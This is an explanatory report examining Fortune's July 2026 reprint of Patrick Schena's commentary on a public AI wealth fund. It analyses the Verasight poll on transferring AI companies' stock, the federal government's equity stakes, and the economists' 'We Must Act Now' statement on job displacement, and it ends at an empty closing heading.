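# Fortune's July 2026 article on a public AI wealth fund: the poll, the Nobel laureates' warning and the $27 billion in federal stakes

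## The article and what it links together

A sovereign wealth fund is a government-owned investment fund with rules on how money comes in, how managers invest it and how the state may spend it. Norway and Alaska each built one from oil revenue. In the summer of 2026, American politicians began to argue about such a fund for artificial intelligence (AI), which would hold stock in the companies that build it and pass some of the gains to the public. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, a left-wing independent, wanted it to hold half of the largest companies' shares. The British magazine Prospect reported that Donald Trump spoke in the Oval Office that June of meeting AI executives to talk about "giving back something to the public".

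Fortune published Patrick Schena's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) on 31 July. Schena linked three separately reported pieces of news: a poll in which about seven in ten Americans backed the transfer of stock, a statement on AI's economic risks whose signatories include 16 Nobel laureates, and about $27 billion in stakes that the federal government has taken in companies since January 2025. He argued that if the government also came to own AI shares, no existing rule would direct the income to people whom AI had harmed.

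The article is one scholar's commentary on other people's findings, reprinted from The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. The Conversation's *Republishing guidelines* allow any outlet to reprint its pieces for free if it credits the author and makes no material edits without the author's approval. Fortune does so routinely, and its page for these reprints, Fortune's *The Conversation*, lists at least three from 13 and 14 July alone. The magazine's own reporting on the federal stakes appeared five days earlier in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026).

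Schena is a professor of practice in economics at Tufts University. According to his staff profile, *Patrick Schena*, he has co-headed the university's network on sovereign wealth, SovereignNet, since 2009, and he worked for 30 years in finance, mainly in asset management. He knows how these funds work, but AI and the labour market are not his field, and on both he relies on the poll and the statement. The website New England Diary ran the same text under the title *Will a federal fund of AI stocks be good for most Americans?* and misspelt his name as Shena. It also printed his declaration that he holds no shares in, and takes no money from, any organisation that would benefit from the article. Tufts itself helps to fund The Conversation's American edition.

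### Schena's argument

Schena opens by asking whether the government should make AI companies hand half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. He writes that about seven in ten Americans "who were asked this question" in June answered yes. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling firm's release of its results, uses the slightly different wording "a fund owned by the American public". Schena adds that Sanders introduced related legislation at around the same time, to give the government oversight of AI and let all Americans profit from it.

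Schena next quotes the 13 July statement, including both its warning of large-scale job displacement, meaning workers losing their jobs to technology, and the hopeful half of the same sentence, about gains in living standards. He then remarks that Americans are growing warier of AI, and turns to his own subject.

He describes a sovereign wealth fund as typically a government body with professional investors and concrete investment goals. Laws define how the fund receives money, and when and why money may be withdrawn. He notes that Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, among others, have begun to include AI-focused funds in their long-term planning. He spends longer on Alaska, whose Permanent Fund has stored the state's surplus oil revenue since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly sum since 1982. He says a fund for AI is a simple and appealing idea, but that setting one up would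 be neither simple nor appealing.

Schena writes that Trump first floated a national fund in February 2025 and that little came of it, but Fortune (2024) reported that he had already called for one in September 2024, in a campaign speech to the Economic Club of New York. Instead of creating a fund, the administration has bought into companies one at a time, in defence, energy, semiconductors and critical minerals. Schena's total of 30 deals and $27 billion matches, after rounding, *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, a public list kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

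Schena adds that AI companies may be next, since Vice President JD Vance signalled in June that the White House was open to taking stakes in them too. According to TelecomLive's *Trump open to 'Sovereign Wealth' fund for AI stakes, says JD Vance*, Vance said on the podcast The Diary of a CEO that Trump liked the idea of partial stakes in the big AI companies as a form of sovereign wealth fund. Digital Today reported that Vance also doubted that taxes alone could spread several trillion dollars of new wealth widely enough. Vance therefore links the fund and the stakes more closely than Schena does, though the administration had not created such a fund by the end of July.

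The article's central observation is about how the government uses income from its shares. Income from the shares it already holds goes back to the government, with no specific use defined beforehand. If Washington later acquired AI shares and treated their income the same way, Schena sees no rule or programme that would direct it to offsetting AI's harms, including harms to jobs and incomes. Readers can easily miss that this second point is conditional.

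Schena, a specialist in sovereign wealth funds, is unsure whether a fund could fill the gap. He lists five questions that the government would have to settle first, including who would choose the companies and what would happen if their stock fell. Owning AI shares, he cautions, would not necessarily make the companies pay for the disruption their products cause. He thinks a fund "could be a start", but making it deliver would take consensus, discipline and strong governance, and he fears that Washington is short of all three.

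### What shares give their owner, and what a fund adds

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and an equity stake is a holding of such shares. The owner can make money from it in two ways. The company may pay part of its profits to shareholders, and that payment is a dividend. Or the share may rise in price, which makes the owner richer on paper at once but in cash only after a sale. Ordinary shares usually carry votes too, with which shareholders elect the board of directors and approve or block certain large decisions. (Alaska uses the word dividend for its yearly payment to residents, but that money comes from a state fund and nobody needs to own a share to receive it. "Citizen payment" is a clearer name.)

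In practice, a shareholder can have some of these rights without the others. Under an August 2025 agreement, the Commerce Department was to receive 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion. Roytburg put the stake's value in late July 2026 at $42 billion. The government can't spend that gain of about $33 billion until it sells the shares. Its votes give it little influence, because it has no seat on Intel's board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

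The government's stake in U.S. Steel is different because it is a golden share, which gives its holder a veto over certain company decisions and often no claim on profits. The government holds it as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. Schena names U.S. Steel and Intel together, then explains that the government benefits when companies pay dividends or when it sells shares at a profit. That explanation fits Intel much better than it fits a golden share, so a total for "stakes" can include holdings that might never yield any income to distribute.

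Sanders values government control of the AI companies at least as much as the money. In the New York Times essay that set out his plan, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he put control first and payments to the public second. Under the plan, the government could use its voting shares and equal representation on each company's board to block decisions that hurt citizens. Schena mentions oversight as an aim once and from then on writes about money, so the article omits much of Sanders's case for public ownership.

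A government can own shares without having a sovereign wealth fund. If the Commerce Department sold its Intel stock tomorrow, the proceeds would, on Schena's account, return to the government with no purpose attached. If a fund owned the stock, a law would already have settled what its managers should do with the proceeds, how much could leave the fund, and for what. Such funds also tend to spread their money over many investments, according to *Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Kumar, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. Kumar also warns that the funds are vulnerable to corruption where transparency rules are weak.

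The federal holdings are much less organized than a fund. Roytburg found them spread across at least four agencies, with no consolidated ledger. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, called the Intel stake "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", which implies that the fund itself was still to come.

Schena's opening sentence asks about Sanders's fund and describes a sovereign wealth fund as one that invests surplus state revenues. Prospect similarly refers to a budget surplus or a windfall, often from commodities. Sanders's fund does not quite fit Schena's definition, because it would start with shares that companies had to hand over rather than with a surplus. A commentary from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, treats this as a fundamental difference from Norway's fund, which grew out of petroleum revenue, and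 from Canada's pension fund, which invests contributions from workers and employers.

### The order of events

Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*, dates Sen. Bernie Sanders's announcement to a video he posted late on Monday 1 June. The bill followed on 18 June, the date on his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Verasight began its survey the same day. Its results page gives 19 June as the end of fieldwork, but its later write-up, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), gives 29 June.

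| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Sanders announces his plan for public ownership of half of the big AI companies |
| 18 June | Sanders introduces the bill; Verasight's survey begins |
| 29 June | Verasight publishes its write-up of the results |
| 13 July | Economists and AI researchers release their statement |
| 26 July | Fortune publishes its own report on the federal stakes |
| 31 July | Fortune publishes Schena's article |

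Whichever end date for the fieldwork is correct, the respondents answered at least two weeks before the statement came out, so they could not have been reacting to it. Sanders could not have been either, because he had announced his plan six weeks earlier.

The laureates' statement does not mention a fund, but a reader of Fortune's headline could easily conclude that they had called for something like Sanders's, or that he was replying to them. The headline says the laureates "just warned" about displaced workers, then adds: "Bernie thinks a sovereign wealth fund may be the answer". The statement is four sentences long, according to KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), a television station's news report. Three of the sentences concern how powerful AI may become and what it could do to the economy. The other, reproduced in MIT Stone Center's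 *We Must Act Now* (2026), calls for studying the economics of such AI and building "incentives, guardrails, and institutions". The organisers' press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), names neither Sanders nor a fund, and Poets&Quants' *Dozens of B-School Profs Warn 'We Must Act Now'* (2026) noted the absence of policy prescriptions. Fortune's own reporter, Lichtenberg (2026), wrote on the day of release that the statement "doesn't claim to have answers". A public fund would be an institution, and some signatories may well favour one, but their signatures are not evidence that they do.

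Fortune probably wrote the headline that pairs the laureates with Sanders. New England Diary's headline for the same text mentions neither. Fortune's headline for another reprint from The Conversation that month ended "Good luck clawing that back", and its headline for Roytburg's report ended "Good luck finding them", so someone at the magazine seems to write the headlines. In the text, Schena discusses Sanders and the signatories in separate paragraphs and attributes no view on a fund to the signatories. The text links them only by saying that the economists and computer scientists "also raised their voices".

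### The inference and its parts

Gioino had already connected Sanders's plan with the federal stakes, writing in Fortune two days after the announcement that the Trump administration had completed the ownership part of the senator's programme and left out only giving the wealth back to the people. Schena's article adds the poll, the statement and the missing rule. His argument is clear, though he never sets it out formally: the public wants a share of AI's gains, experts warn of harm to workers, and the government already buys stakes in companies, but nothing links those stakes to the share the public wants. To conclude from this that the United States should have an AI fund, one needs at least the following claims.

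1. Most Americans want the public to own a large part of the AI companies, and would go on wanting it once they knew the terms.
2. AI is displacing workers, or will, on a scale that calls for public money.
3. The federal stakes are a working precedent for owning shares in AI companies.
4. No present rule directs income from such shares to the people whom AI harms.
5. AI companies' shares will yield money at the time when displaced workers need it.
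6. A fund would get that money to them better than a tax or ordinary public spending would.

Schena reports evidence on the poll, the warning and the deals, but he cites no source when he says there is no rule. He does not argue that the money would arrive when workers needed it, though he asks what happens if the companies' stock prices fall. He also does not compare a wealth fund with taxes and ordinary spending. Vance's remark about the limits of tax policy comes closer to that comparison than anything Schena writes.

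## The survey on transferring AI companies' stock to the public

Schena's evidence that Americans want to own part of the AI companies comes from a single question that Verasight asked 849 people in June 2026. Sanders later cited the result in a post on X, which the brokerage Webull quoted on its website: "69% of Americans support my bill". That is not quite right, because the 69% comes from the half of the sample who did not see his name.

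### Who answered

Verasight surveys members of a standing panel and pays them in points, which they can exchange for cash, gift cards or donations. It recruits members by contacting random addresses, texting random people, and targeting people online. Online targeting doesn't ensure random selection, so the panel is only partly a random sample of the country. For the June survey, Verasight invited members by email and kept 1,690 adults after removing those who failed attention checks or finished in under 30% of the median time.

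Verasight then weighted the answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample resembled the adult population. It took its targets for age, race, sex, income, education and region from the Current Population Survey, a monthly federal survey of households. It also matched the sample to national figures for party allegiance and the 2024 presidential vote. Because opinion on the stock transfer divides by party, a surplus of Democrats would have inflated the measured support.

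Weighting cannot remove every difference between people who join survey panels and people who do not, but there is little sign that Verasight's online panel contains too many AI enthusiasts. Of its respondents, 24% never use AI tools. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel, 21% had not used AI in the past month.

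Verasight gives two end dates for the fieldwork, 19 June and 29 June. The later date is probably a mistake, because the write-up that gives it came out that same day, and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) also gives 19 June. If so, respondents had little chance to learn what was in the bill. The Associated Press, in a report that Newsday carried, had only just described a summary of its terms.

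### Two versions of one question

Verasight ran a split-sample experiment, randomly assigning respondents to one of two wordings of the same question. Half read that "a Senator" had recently proposed legislation that would require AI companies to give up half of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". The other half read the same sentence with "Senator Bernie Sanders" in place of "a Senator". Everyone then chose among four answers. Because the wording was assigned at random, any difference between the two halves that is too large to be chance must come from the name.

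| Answer | "a Senator" (849 people) | "Senator Bernie Sanders" (841 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |
| **Total support** | **69%** | **64%** |

Schena's paraphrase mentions the government and a sovereign wealth fund, neither of which Verasight's respondents read about. A fund that belongs to the public would presumably need a public body to manage it, so the two descriptions may mean much the same in practice. But people can like the idea of a fund that belongs to the public and dislike the idea of the government owning shares, and polls on government shareholding suggest that many do. Verasight's wording is also broader than the bill, because it refers to AI companies in general, while the bill covers only the largest.

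Support was highest among young people and Democrats, but more than half of every group in the table favoured the transfer when the question did not mention Sanders.

| Group | "a Senator" | "Senator Bernie Sanders" |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 81% | 69% |
| Aged 30–49 | 69% | 69% |
| Aged 50–64 | 66% | 61% |
| Aged 65 and over | 62% | 57% |
| Democrats | 82% | – |
| Independents | 77% | – |
| Republicans | 59% | 48% |

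Republicans are the only party for which Verasight's write-up gives a figure on the Sanders version. It also reports that support varied little with education or income.

### Whether Sanders's name made a difference

Verasight reports a margin of error of ±2.8 points for the full sample, and notes that this includes the effect of weighting. One can work backwards to find how large that effect is. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is

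1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of people giving a certain answer. The margin is widest when p is 0.5, and pollsters normally quote that case. With n = 1,690 it comes to 2.4 points. Verasight's 2.8 is about 1.17 times as large, and the square of 1.17 is about 1.4. Statisticians call this number the design effect, the factor by which weighting inflates the variance of an estimate. Verasight's 1,690 weighted answers are therefore about as precise as 1,200 answers from a simple random sample. There is nothing unusual in that. The Annenberg Public Policy Center states its own design effect as 1.67, and the same formula then reproduces its published margin of ±3.48 for 1,320 people.

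The ±2.8-point margin of error does not apply to the 69%, because only half of the sample answered that version of the question. For 849 people the formula gives 3.4 points, and the correction for weighting raises it to about 4. The plausible range is roughly 65% to 73% for the version with an unnamed senator and 60% to 68% for the version with Sanders, so sampling error alone can't account for either majority.

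The 5-point gap between the versions is less certain. At support levels of 69% and 64%, the separate margins of error are 3.7 and 3.8 points. Because the two groups are independent, the margin on the gap is √(3.7² + 3.8²), or about 5.3 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no effect to a loss of about ten points, and Verasight has not firmly established that Sanders's name reduces support for the plan. If the calculation ignored weighting, the margin would be 4.5 points and the gap would wrongly appear significant. Because the percentages are rounded to whole numbers, the unrounded gap could also be anywhere from about 4 to 6 points.

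There are hints that the name affected people's answers. The share answering "somewhat support" fell by 8 points, against a margin of error of about 5.5, while the shares at both extremes rose by 3, as one would expect if a famous name hardened some people's views in each direction. Among Republicans, support fell by 11 points. If Republicans made up a third of each half of the sample, or about 280 people in each, the margin of error on that fall would be just under 10 points, and the fall would account for nearly 4 of the 5 points lost overall.

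These comparisons are less trustworthy than the main one because they come from looking through the results for large differences. The same search turns up a 12-point fall among people under 30, which is hard to explain by politics because Sanders has long drawn much of his support from the young. With perhaps 170 people of that age in each half of the sample, the margin of error on that fall is about 11 points, and a table with this many rows will usually contain one or two swings that are due to chance.

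### The party figures do not average to 69%

Verasight's age figures are consistent with its overall result. Their average, weighted by group size, is 69% if about a fifth of American adults are under 30, a third are between 30 and 49, and a little under a quarter are in each of the older groups.

The party figures fail it. Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a poll of 1,004 likely voters for the news site Puck, found 38% Republicans, 36% Democrats and 23% independents. Applying those shares to Verasight's figures gives

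(0.36 × 82 + 0.23 × 77 + 0.38 × 59) / 0.97 = 71.8

The result hardly depends on which poll one uses. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulating AI, had 35% Democrats, 34% Republicans and 28% independents, which gives an average of 72.5. Many independents lean towards one party. Counting them with that party, as Puck also does, makes the split 46% to 46% with 9% in the middle, and the average is then 71.1. Rounding can account for about one point of the difference, but not two or three.

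The total for the half that saw "a Senator" may be lower because some respondents belong to none of the three groups. The survey covered all adults, including people who do not vote and may not think of themselves even as independents. If these respondents were a tenth of the sample and only 44% of them supported the transfer, the total would be 69%. An excess of Republicans in that half would also lower its total, but this is less likely. The excess would have to be about nine points above the even split, and Verasight weighted the whole sample by party and then divided it at random. Verasight may also have calculated the party figures with other weights, or from a slightly different set of responses. Its write-up offers no explanation.

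The mismatch has little effect on the 69%, which the age figures support, but it is a reason to treat the party figures as approximate, especially the Republican one, because claims of agreement between the parties depend on it. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026) reported that Verasight's chief executive, Ben Leff, saw bipartisan support for spreading AI's gains more broadly. The margin of error for a group of this size is about 7 points, so a Republican majority is probable at 59%, but at 48%, the figure with Sanders's name attached, it is impossible to tell whether Republicans were for or against the plan.

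### What the 69% measures

Respondents could not answer "don't know" to the question about transferring stock. Verasight offered two degrees of support and two of opposition, so anyone without a view had to pick one of them or leave the survey. Other questions let people say they were unsure or didn't know enough, and many did. 33% were unsure or felt they had too little information to say whether AI companies propose regulations to protect the public or themselves. 35% were unsure whether the government or AI companies should have the final say in safety disputes. 56% were not familiar enough with a dispute between the government and the AI company Anthropic to judge whom to trust.

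A one-day-old bill is hardly a more familiar subject. As an illustration, suppose that a third of the supporters and a third of the opponents would have chosen "not sure" about the stock transfer. Support would then be about 46% and opposition about 21%. Supporters would still outnumber opponents by more than two to one, but it would be inaccurate to say that most Americans backed the plan. If the undecided third had instead come in equal numbers from each side, support would be about 52%, still a majority.

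Most of the support was also mild. Only 21% were strongly in favour, and more than two-thirds of the supporters chose "somewhat". This does not make the plan unpopular, since opposition was mild too, but the headline figure depends largely on people who could be persuaded to change their minds.

Verasight gave respondents no arguments for or against the transfer. Its question does not mention what a transfer might cost, whether shareholders would be paid for their stock, or what the fund would do with it. In *Most Americans now say the public should own half*, the technology news site TNW lists objections that such a question could include: that the plan would take private property by force, discourage investment, and drive AI development abroad. TNW also warned that asking whether companies should be "forced" to hand over stock invites a different answer from asking about the trade-offs.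 The warning about trade-offs is fair, but Verasight's question used the word "require", and a question with "force" in it might well have drawn less support.

Two pollsters asked similar questions about reviewing advanced AI before release in the same month, and their results give a rough idea of how much the format matters. Verasight asked about requiring independent reviews of the most powerful AI systems before companies deploy them. It gave no arguments and no "not sure" option, and 89% were in favour. AIPI asked likely voters about a formal safety review for the most advanced models before release, summarised the case for and against, and let people answer "not sure". Support was 65%, with 19% opposed and 15% unsure. Excluding those who were unsure raises support to 77%, which removes about half of the 24-point difference between the polls. The arguments, the different population and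 the differences between the two proposals must explain the rest. A similar drop would take support for the stock transfer below 50%, but the size of the drop may differ between subjects.

Earlier questions in the survey may have influenced answers about the stock transfer, an influence pollsters call an order effect. The stock transfer comes near the end of the questions in the order Verasight published them. Earlier items asked whether AI would reduce job opportunities (72% agreed), how anxious people felt about its effects on work, privacy and relationships, and how concerned they were about biological weapons, job loss, cyberattacks and AI that humans can no longer shut down. Two of the three possible answers to the item on concern expressed some, and 87% chose one of those two for job loss. Someone who has spent several minutes considering the dangers of AI may be more willing to take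 stock from the companies that make it.

The direction of the earlier questions' effect is uncertain, because Verasight also asked what excited people about AI, in fields including medicine and science. The experiment also cannot measure the size of this effect, because both halves of the sample answered the same earlier questions. The random division isolates only the effect of Sanders's name.

### Polls on government ownership

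The greatest contrast with Verasight's result comes from a CNBC poll in July on the administration's purchases of company shares. According to International Business Times' *Trump Administration Is Taking Ownership In Private Companies* (2026), 19% of Americans supported the government's taking part-ownership of American companies, 49% disapproved and 32% were undecided. Schena sets these same deals beside the Verasight survey, which could easily give the mistaken impression that the government had begun to do what seven in ten Americans want.

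The two polls differ in several ways, and it is impossible to say how much each difference affected the results. CNBC asked about government ownership of stock in companies of every kind, while Verasight asked about public ownership of stock in AI companies. CNBC also recorded undecided respondents. Its poll concerned an existing policy of a president whom many respondents oppose, so some Democrats who would welcome public ownership under Sanders may have disapproved of it under Trump. Still, the gap between the results is too large to read the 69% as approval of government shareholding in general.

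Voters' answers can change this much even within a single survey, depending on whether they are asked about a specific deal or the general principle. In August 2025, just after the Intel deal, Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters about it, describing Intel as a financially troubled chipmaker that would give the government 10% of its stock in exchange for about $9 billion in grants. Of these voters, 43% were in favour, 38% were opposed and 19% were unsure. Yet only 23% thought it appropriate for the federal government to take a significant stake in a private company, and 56% disapproved. Voters also preferred, by 43% to 32%, that the government sell the stock as quickly as possible, whereas a long-term fund would hold it. That same month PUP Research announced "a clear and bipartisan level of support" for the administration's action, according to The Washington Times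 (2025). It had surveyed 600 people and presented the policy as a way to level the playing field with China.

Public ownership also polls badly as part of a socialist programme. Puck asked voters whether each of several policies associated with the Democratic Socialists of America would make them more or less likely to vote for a candidate. For government ownership of major transport and energy infrastructure, 21% said more likely and 39% said less likely, while for higher taxes on high earners, 61% said more likely and 20% said less likely.

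Democratic voters are friendlier to the idea. In October, the People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank, published results from a poll of Democratic voters that one of its writers had commissioned. The think tank's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) reports that a supermajority supported public ownership and operation of healthcare and the electrical grid, and a slight majority supported it for railways. For AI, it says only that far more of these voters supported public ownership and operation than opposed it. That goes further than the Sanders bill because it includes running the companies as well as owning them.

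### Polls on taxes and payments

A government can also share out AI's gains without owning stock, by taxing AI companies and spending the money. Pollsters have found about as much support for this as Verasight found for the stock transfer, and in some cases more. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, reported in July that 74% of voters supported taxing AI companies to fund retraining for displaced workers, and the same share supported a tax to fund a job-creation programme. Support was 70% for expanded unemployment insurance and 59% for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. Voters were keener on money for people who lose their jobs than on money for everyone, and a fund that pays every American the same sum would be the less popular kind of spending.

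Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* describes a poll conducted the same month by the non-profit, which rates companies on how they treat workers and the public. It asked whether everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth that AI companies generate, and 65% agreed, including 75% of Democrats, 62% of Republicans and 57% of independents. Asked how to do it, almost every group preferred a cash payment from a tax on AI profits. Only the youngest leaned towards ownership stakes, share transfers and similar schemes, which agrees with Verasight's finding that people under 30 were the most favourable to the stock transfer. The poll also indicates that a public shareholding is a second choice for most other people. It is unclear why independents were the least favourable group here but close to the Democrats in Verasight's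 survey.

Percentages are much lower when people pick from a list than when they judge one proposal. On 3 to 8 June, two weeks before the survey that Schena cites, Verasight asked another 1,000 members of its panel which of seven ideas about AI they would ask policymakers to adopt. Respondents could tick more than one. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that the most popular idea, at 39.9%, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a payment to all Americans. Free retraining followed at 37.3%, easier access to unemployment benefits at 36.3% and an end to tax breaks for data centres at 35.9%. Only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing. The 39.9% does not contradict the 69%, because people can leave a box empty without opposing the idea. The 39.9% is closer to the share of people who would ask for such a policy, while the 69% is closer to the share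 who would go along with it if someone else proposed it.

Few pollsters have made people choose between sharing the gains and something else they might value. One pollster offered a choice between "help for American workers who lose their jobs to AI" and incentives for technology companies, so that America would outcompete the rest of the world. Gizmodo reported that nearly 60% chose help for workers, as did 67% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 50% of Trump voters. The trade-off was lopsided, because the pollster noted that the companies might profit while eliminating American jobs but mentioned no drawback to helping workers.

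### How firm the support is

The best reason to think the support is real is that it fits much else that Americans tell pollsters. In a CBS News (2026) poll in May, 78% said AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and 78% said the companies were trying to gain more power for themselves. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reported that 52% of voters now considered big technology companies the greater threat to the country's future, while 47% chose big government. In 2019, 58% had chosen big government and 35% big technology companies. Distrust of the wealthy is older and wider than distrust of AI. When Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,265 people in December 2025, 64% agreed that things in America are rigged for the elite, including 41% of Trump voters.

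Many Republicans share this outlook. In the Annenberg survey, 58% of them thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 50% expected AI to harm employment over the next ten years, while 16% expected it to help. A Republican majority for some way of sharing the gains is therefore believable, especially since Just Capital found one of 62% with a different question. Support also does not seem to rest on personal financial loss. In the question Verasight lists just before the one on stock, 63% said AI companies had made no difference to their own finances, and only 25% said the companies had made them worse.

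But these polls are evidence of a general wish for AI companies to give something back, and don't show that people have settled on a fund or on transferring half of the stock. The evidence for that more specific claim is a single Verasight question, and opinion on it is probably shallow. In Puck's July poll, only 4% of voters named AI as the first or second biggest issue facing the country, against 45% for the cost of living. Many people can sincerely favor a policy they have thought little about, then abandon it once a party they trust opposes it. The drop in support among Republicans who saw Sanders's name may be an early example of this, if it wasn't chance.

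Opinion on AI has also moved quickly where people have had a reason to think about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in the spring and summer of 2026. Opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, while views on regulation barely changed. The correlation between people's two answers about data centres was 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match. Sanders's plan is newer and more abstract than a local data centre, and opinion on it could harden for or against it. At the end of October, the People's Policy Project still relied on Verasight's June figures when it called the plan "incredibly popular across the political spectrum".

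## The economists' statement and its warning about jobs

Schena's evidence that AI threatens jobs is "We Must Act Now", a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers released on 13 July 2026. It is 88 words long and contains no data, so its value as evidence depends on who signed it and exactly what they agreed to.

### The four sentences

The full text of the statement is in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. The statement opens with the claim that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". According to its second sentence, such AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. The predicted speed of this change explains the urgency more than its size does. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, said in the press release that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades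 to adapt, whereas AI "may give us only a few years".

The statement mentions jobs only in its third sentence, which gives "large-scale job displacement" as an example of a risk and "major gains in living standards" as an example of an opportunity. The signatories do not say how many lost jobs would count as large-scale, or over what period. Displacement also differs from unemployment, because a worker who loses a job to AI may soon find another.

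In the last sentence, the signatories call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to study the economics of "transformative AI", meaning AI that could change the economy on this scale, and to steer it so that it "complements humans". To an economist, a technology complements workers if it makes their labour more valuable, as when software lets an accountant serve twice as many clients. It substitutes for workers if it can do their work instead, as when software lets clients do without an accountant. This preference for complements is the closest the signatories come to a position on policy.

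The statement's first three sentences use "may" or "could", and only the last uses "must". The signatories propose no policy or fund, and they give no probability or forecast of job losses. Economists who put the chance of mass displacement at one in ten or nine in ten could sign it equally honestly. Axios attributed the breadth of agreement to this, writing that the organisers had kept the statement "tight and vague".

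### Organisers and signatories

Four economists organised the statement. Erik Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Ajay Agrawal teaches at the University of Toronto's business school, and Tom Cunningham is a researcher at METR, a group that tests what advanced AI systems can do. Korinek is a University of Virginia professor on leave at Anthropic. He heads its work on the economics of transformative AI, according to *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026).

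The laureates who signed include Michael Spence, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. The Decoder, a technology news site, also names Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke. The signatories differ widely in politics. Axios places Krugman on the left, and the historian Niall Ferguson and the economist Tyler Cowen on the right. Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under Joe Biden, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun also signed.

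Acemoglu and Johnson, who shared the 2024 economics prize, attracted the most notice because they had long played down the threat to jobs, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the economy*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, recalled that Acemoglu had called much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless", and that many of Acemoglu's projections had puzzled Brynjolfsson. Lichtenberg credits the phrase in his title to Korinek, but the press release attributes it to Cunningham. Economists had begun to change their minds before July. In April, Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* reported that economists still saw little evidence of disruption in the job market but had started to think it possible.

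News outlets reported different numbers of laureates. The Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026), published at 7:23 a.m. New York time, counted 15. Lichtenberg had 16 by 9:44, and the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) also had 16 at noon, as did the organisers' press release. Most likely one laureate signed late and Reuters had used an earlier list. Washington Examiner's *Top economists and AI leaders warn of 'unprecedented transformation'* similarly gives "almost 200 signatories", while others give more than 200. The list kept growing after the release, and Axios reported later that week that it was approaching 2,000 names. Schena's figure of 16 therefore describes the list as it stood on the first day.

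Some signatories work for companies with a lot of money at stake. Reuters named OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. It is unclear whether their interests would lead them to overstate or understate the threat to jobs. AI companies gain when investors believe their products will transform the economy, but talk of mass job losses makes taxes and regulation more likely. The Next Web reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had been softening their forecasts of job losses only days before the statement. Academic signatories have a smaller interest, since the statement calls for more research into a subject many of them study. None of this is a strong reason to dismiss the statement, which would be nearly as notable without the company employees.

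### What a signature is worth as evidence

A signature is informative to the extent that its owner would have withheld it if the risk were not serious. In terms of odds,

odds after signing = odds before × P(signs | risk is serious) / P(signs | risk is not serious)

Suppose a researcher who has warned about AI for years would sign with probability 0.95 if the risk were serious and 0.90 if it were not. The ratio is about 1.06, so an outsider learns almost nothing from the signature. For a long-standing sceptic the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.1, and the signature would raise the odds that the risk is serious fivefold. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the name of a sceptic like Acemoglu matters more than most. Having 2,000 names is also not ten times as persuasive as having 200, because the ratios can be multiplied together only if people judge independently, and economists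 read the same papers and notice which of their colleagues have signed.

The statement is therefore reasonable evidence that informed people of different politics, including former doubters, now take large-scale job displacement seriously. It gives no estimate of how likely or how large that displacement would be. It also doesn't show how common this view is among informed people, because the list of signatories leaves out those who declined to sign and those the organisers never approached.

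Acemoglu signed the statement but told The New York Times, as The Next Web reported, that he still doubted AI would advance as fast as its promoters claim. He worried that if AI did to office work what robots had done to factories, only faster, it "would be really disruptive". Two months before he signed, he had written in a poll of economists that evidence of harm to highly skilled workers was "scant" outside coding.

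Nobel laureates had signed warnings about AI and work before. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported in September 2025 that ten Nobel winners and about 200 others had called for international limits on AI development, citing mass unemployment among the dangers. Their request to governments was specific and set a deadline of the end of 2026. More laureates signed the July statement, but its request was much less demanding.

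### Economists' estimates

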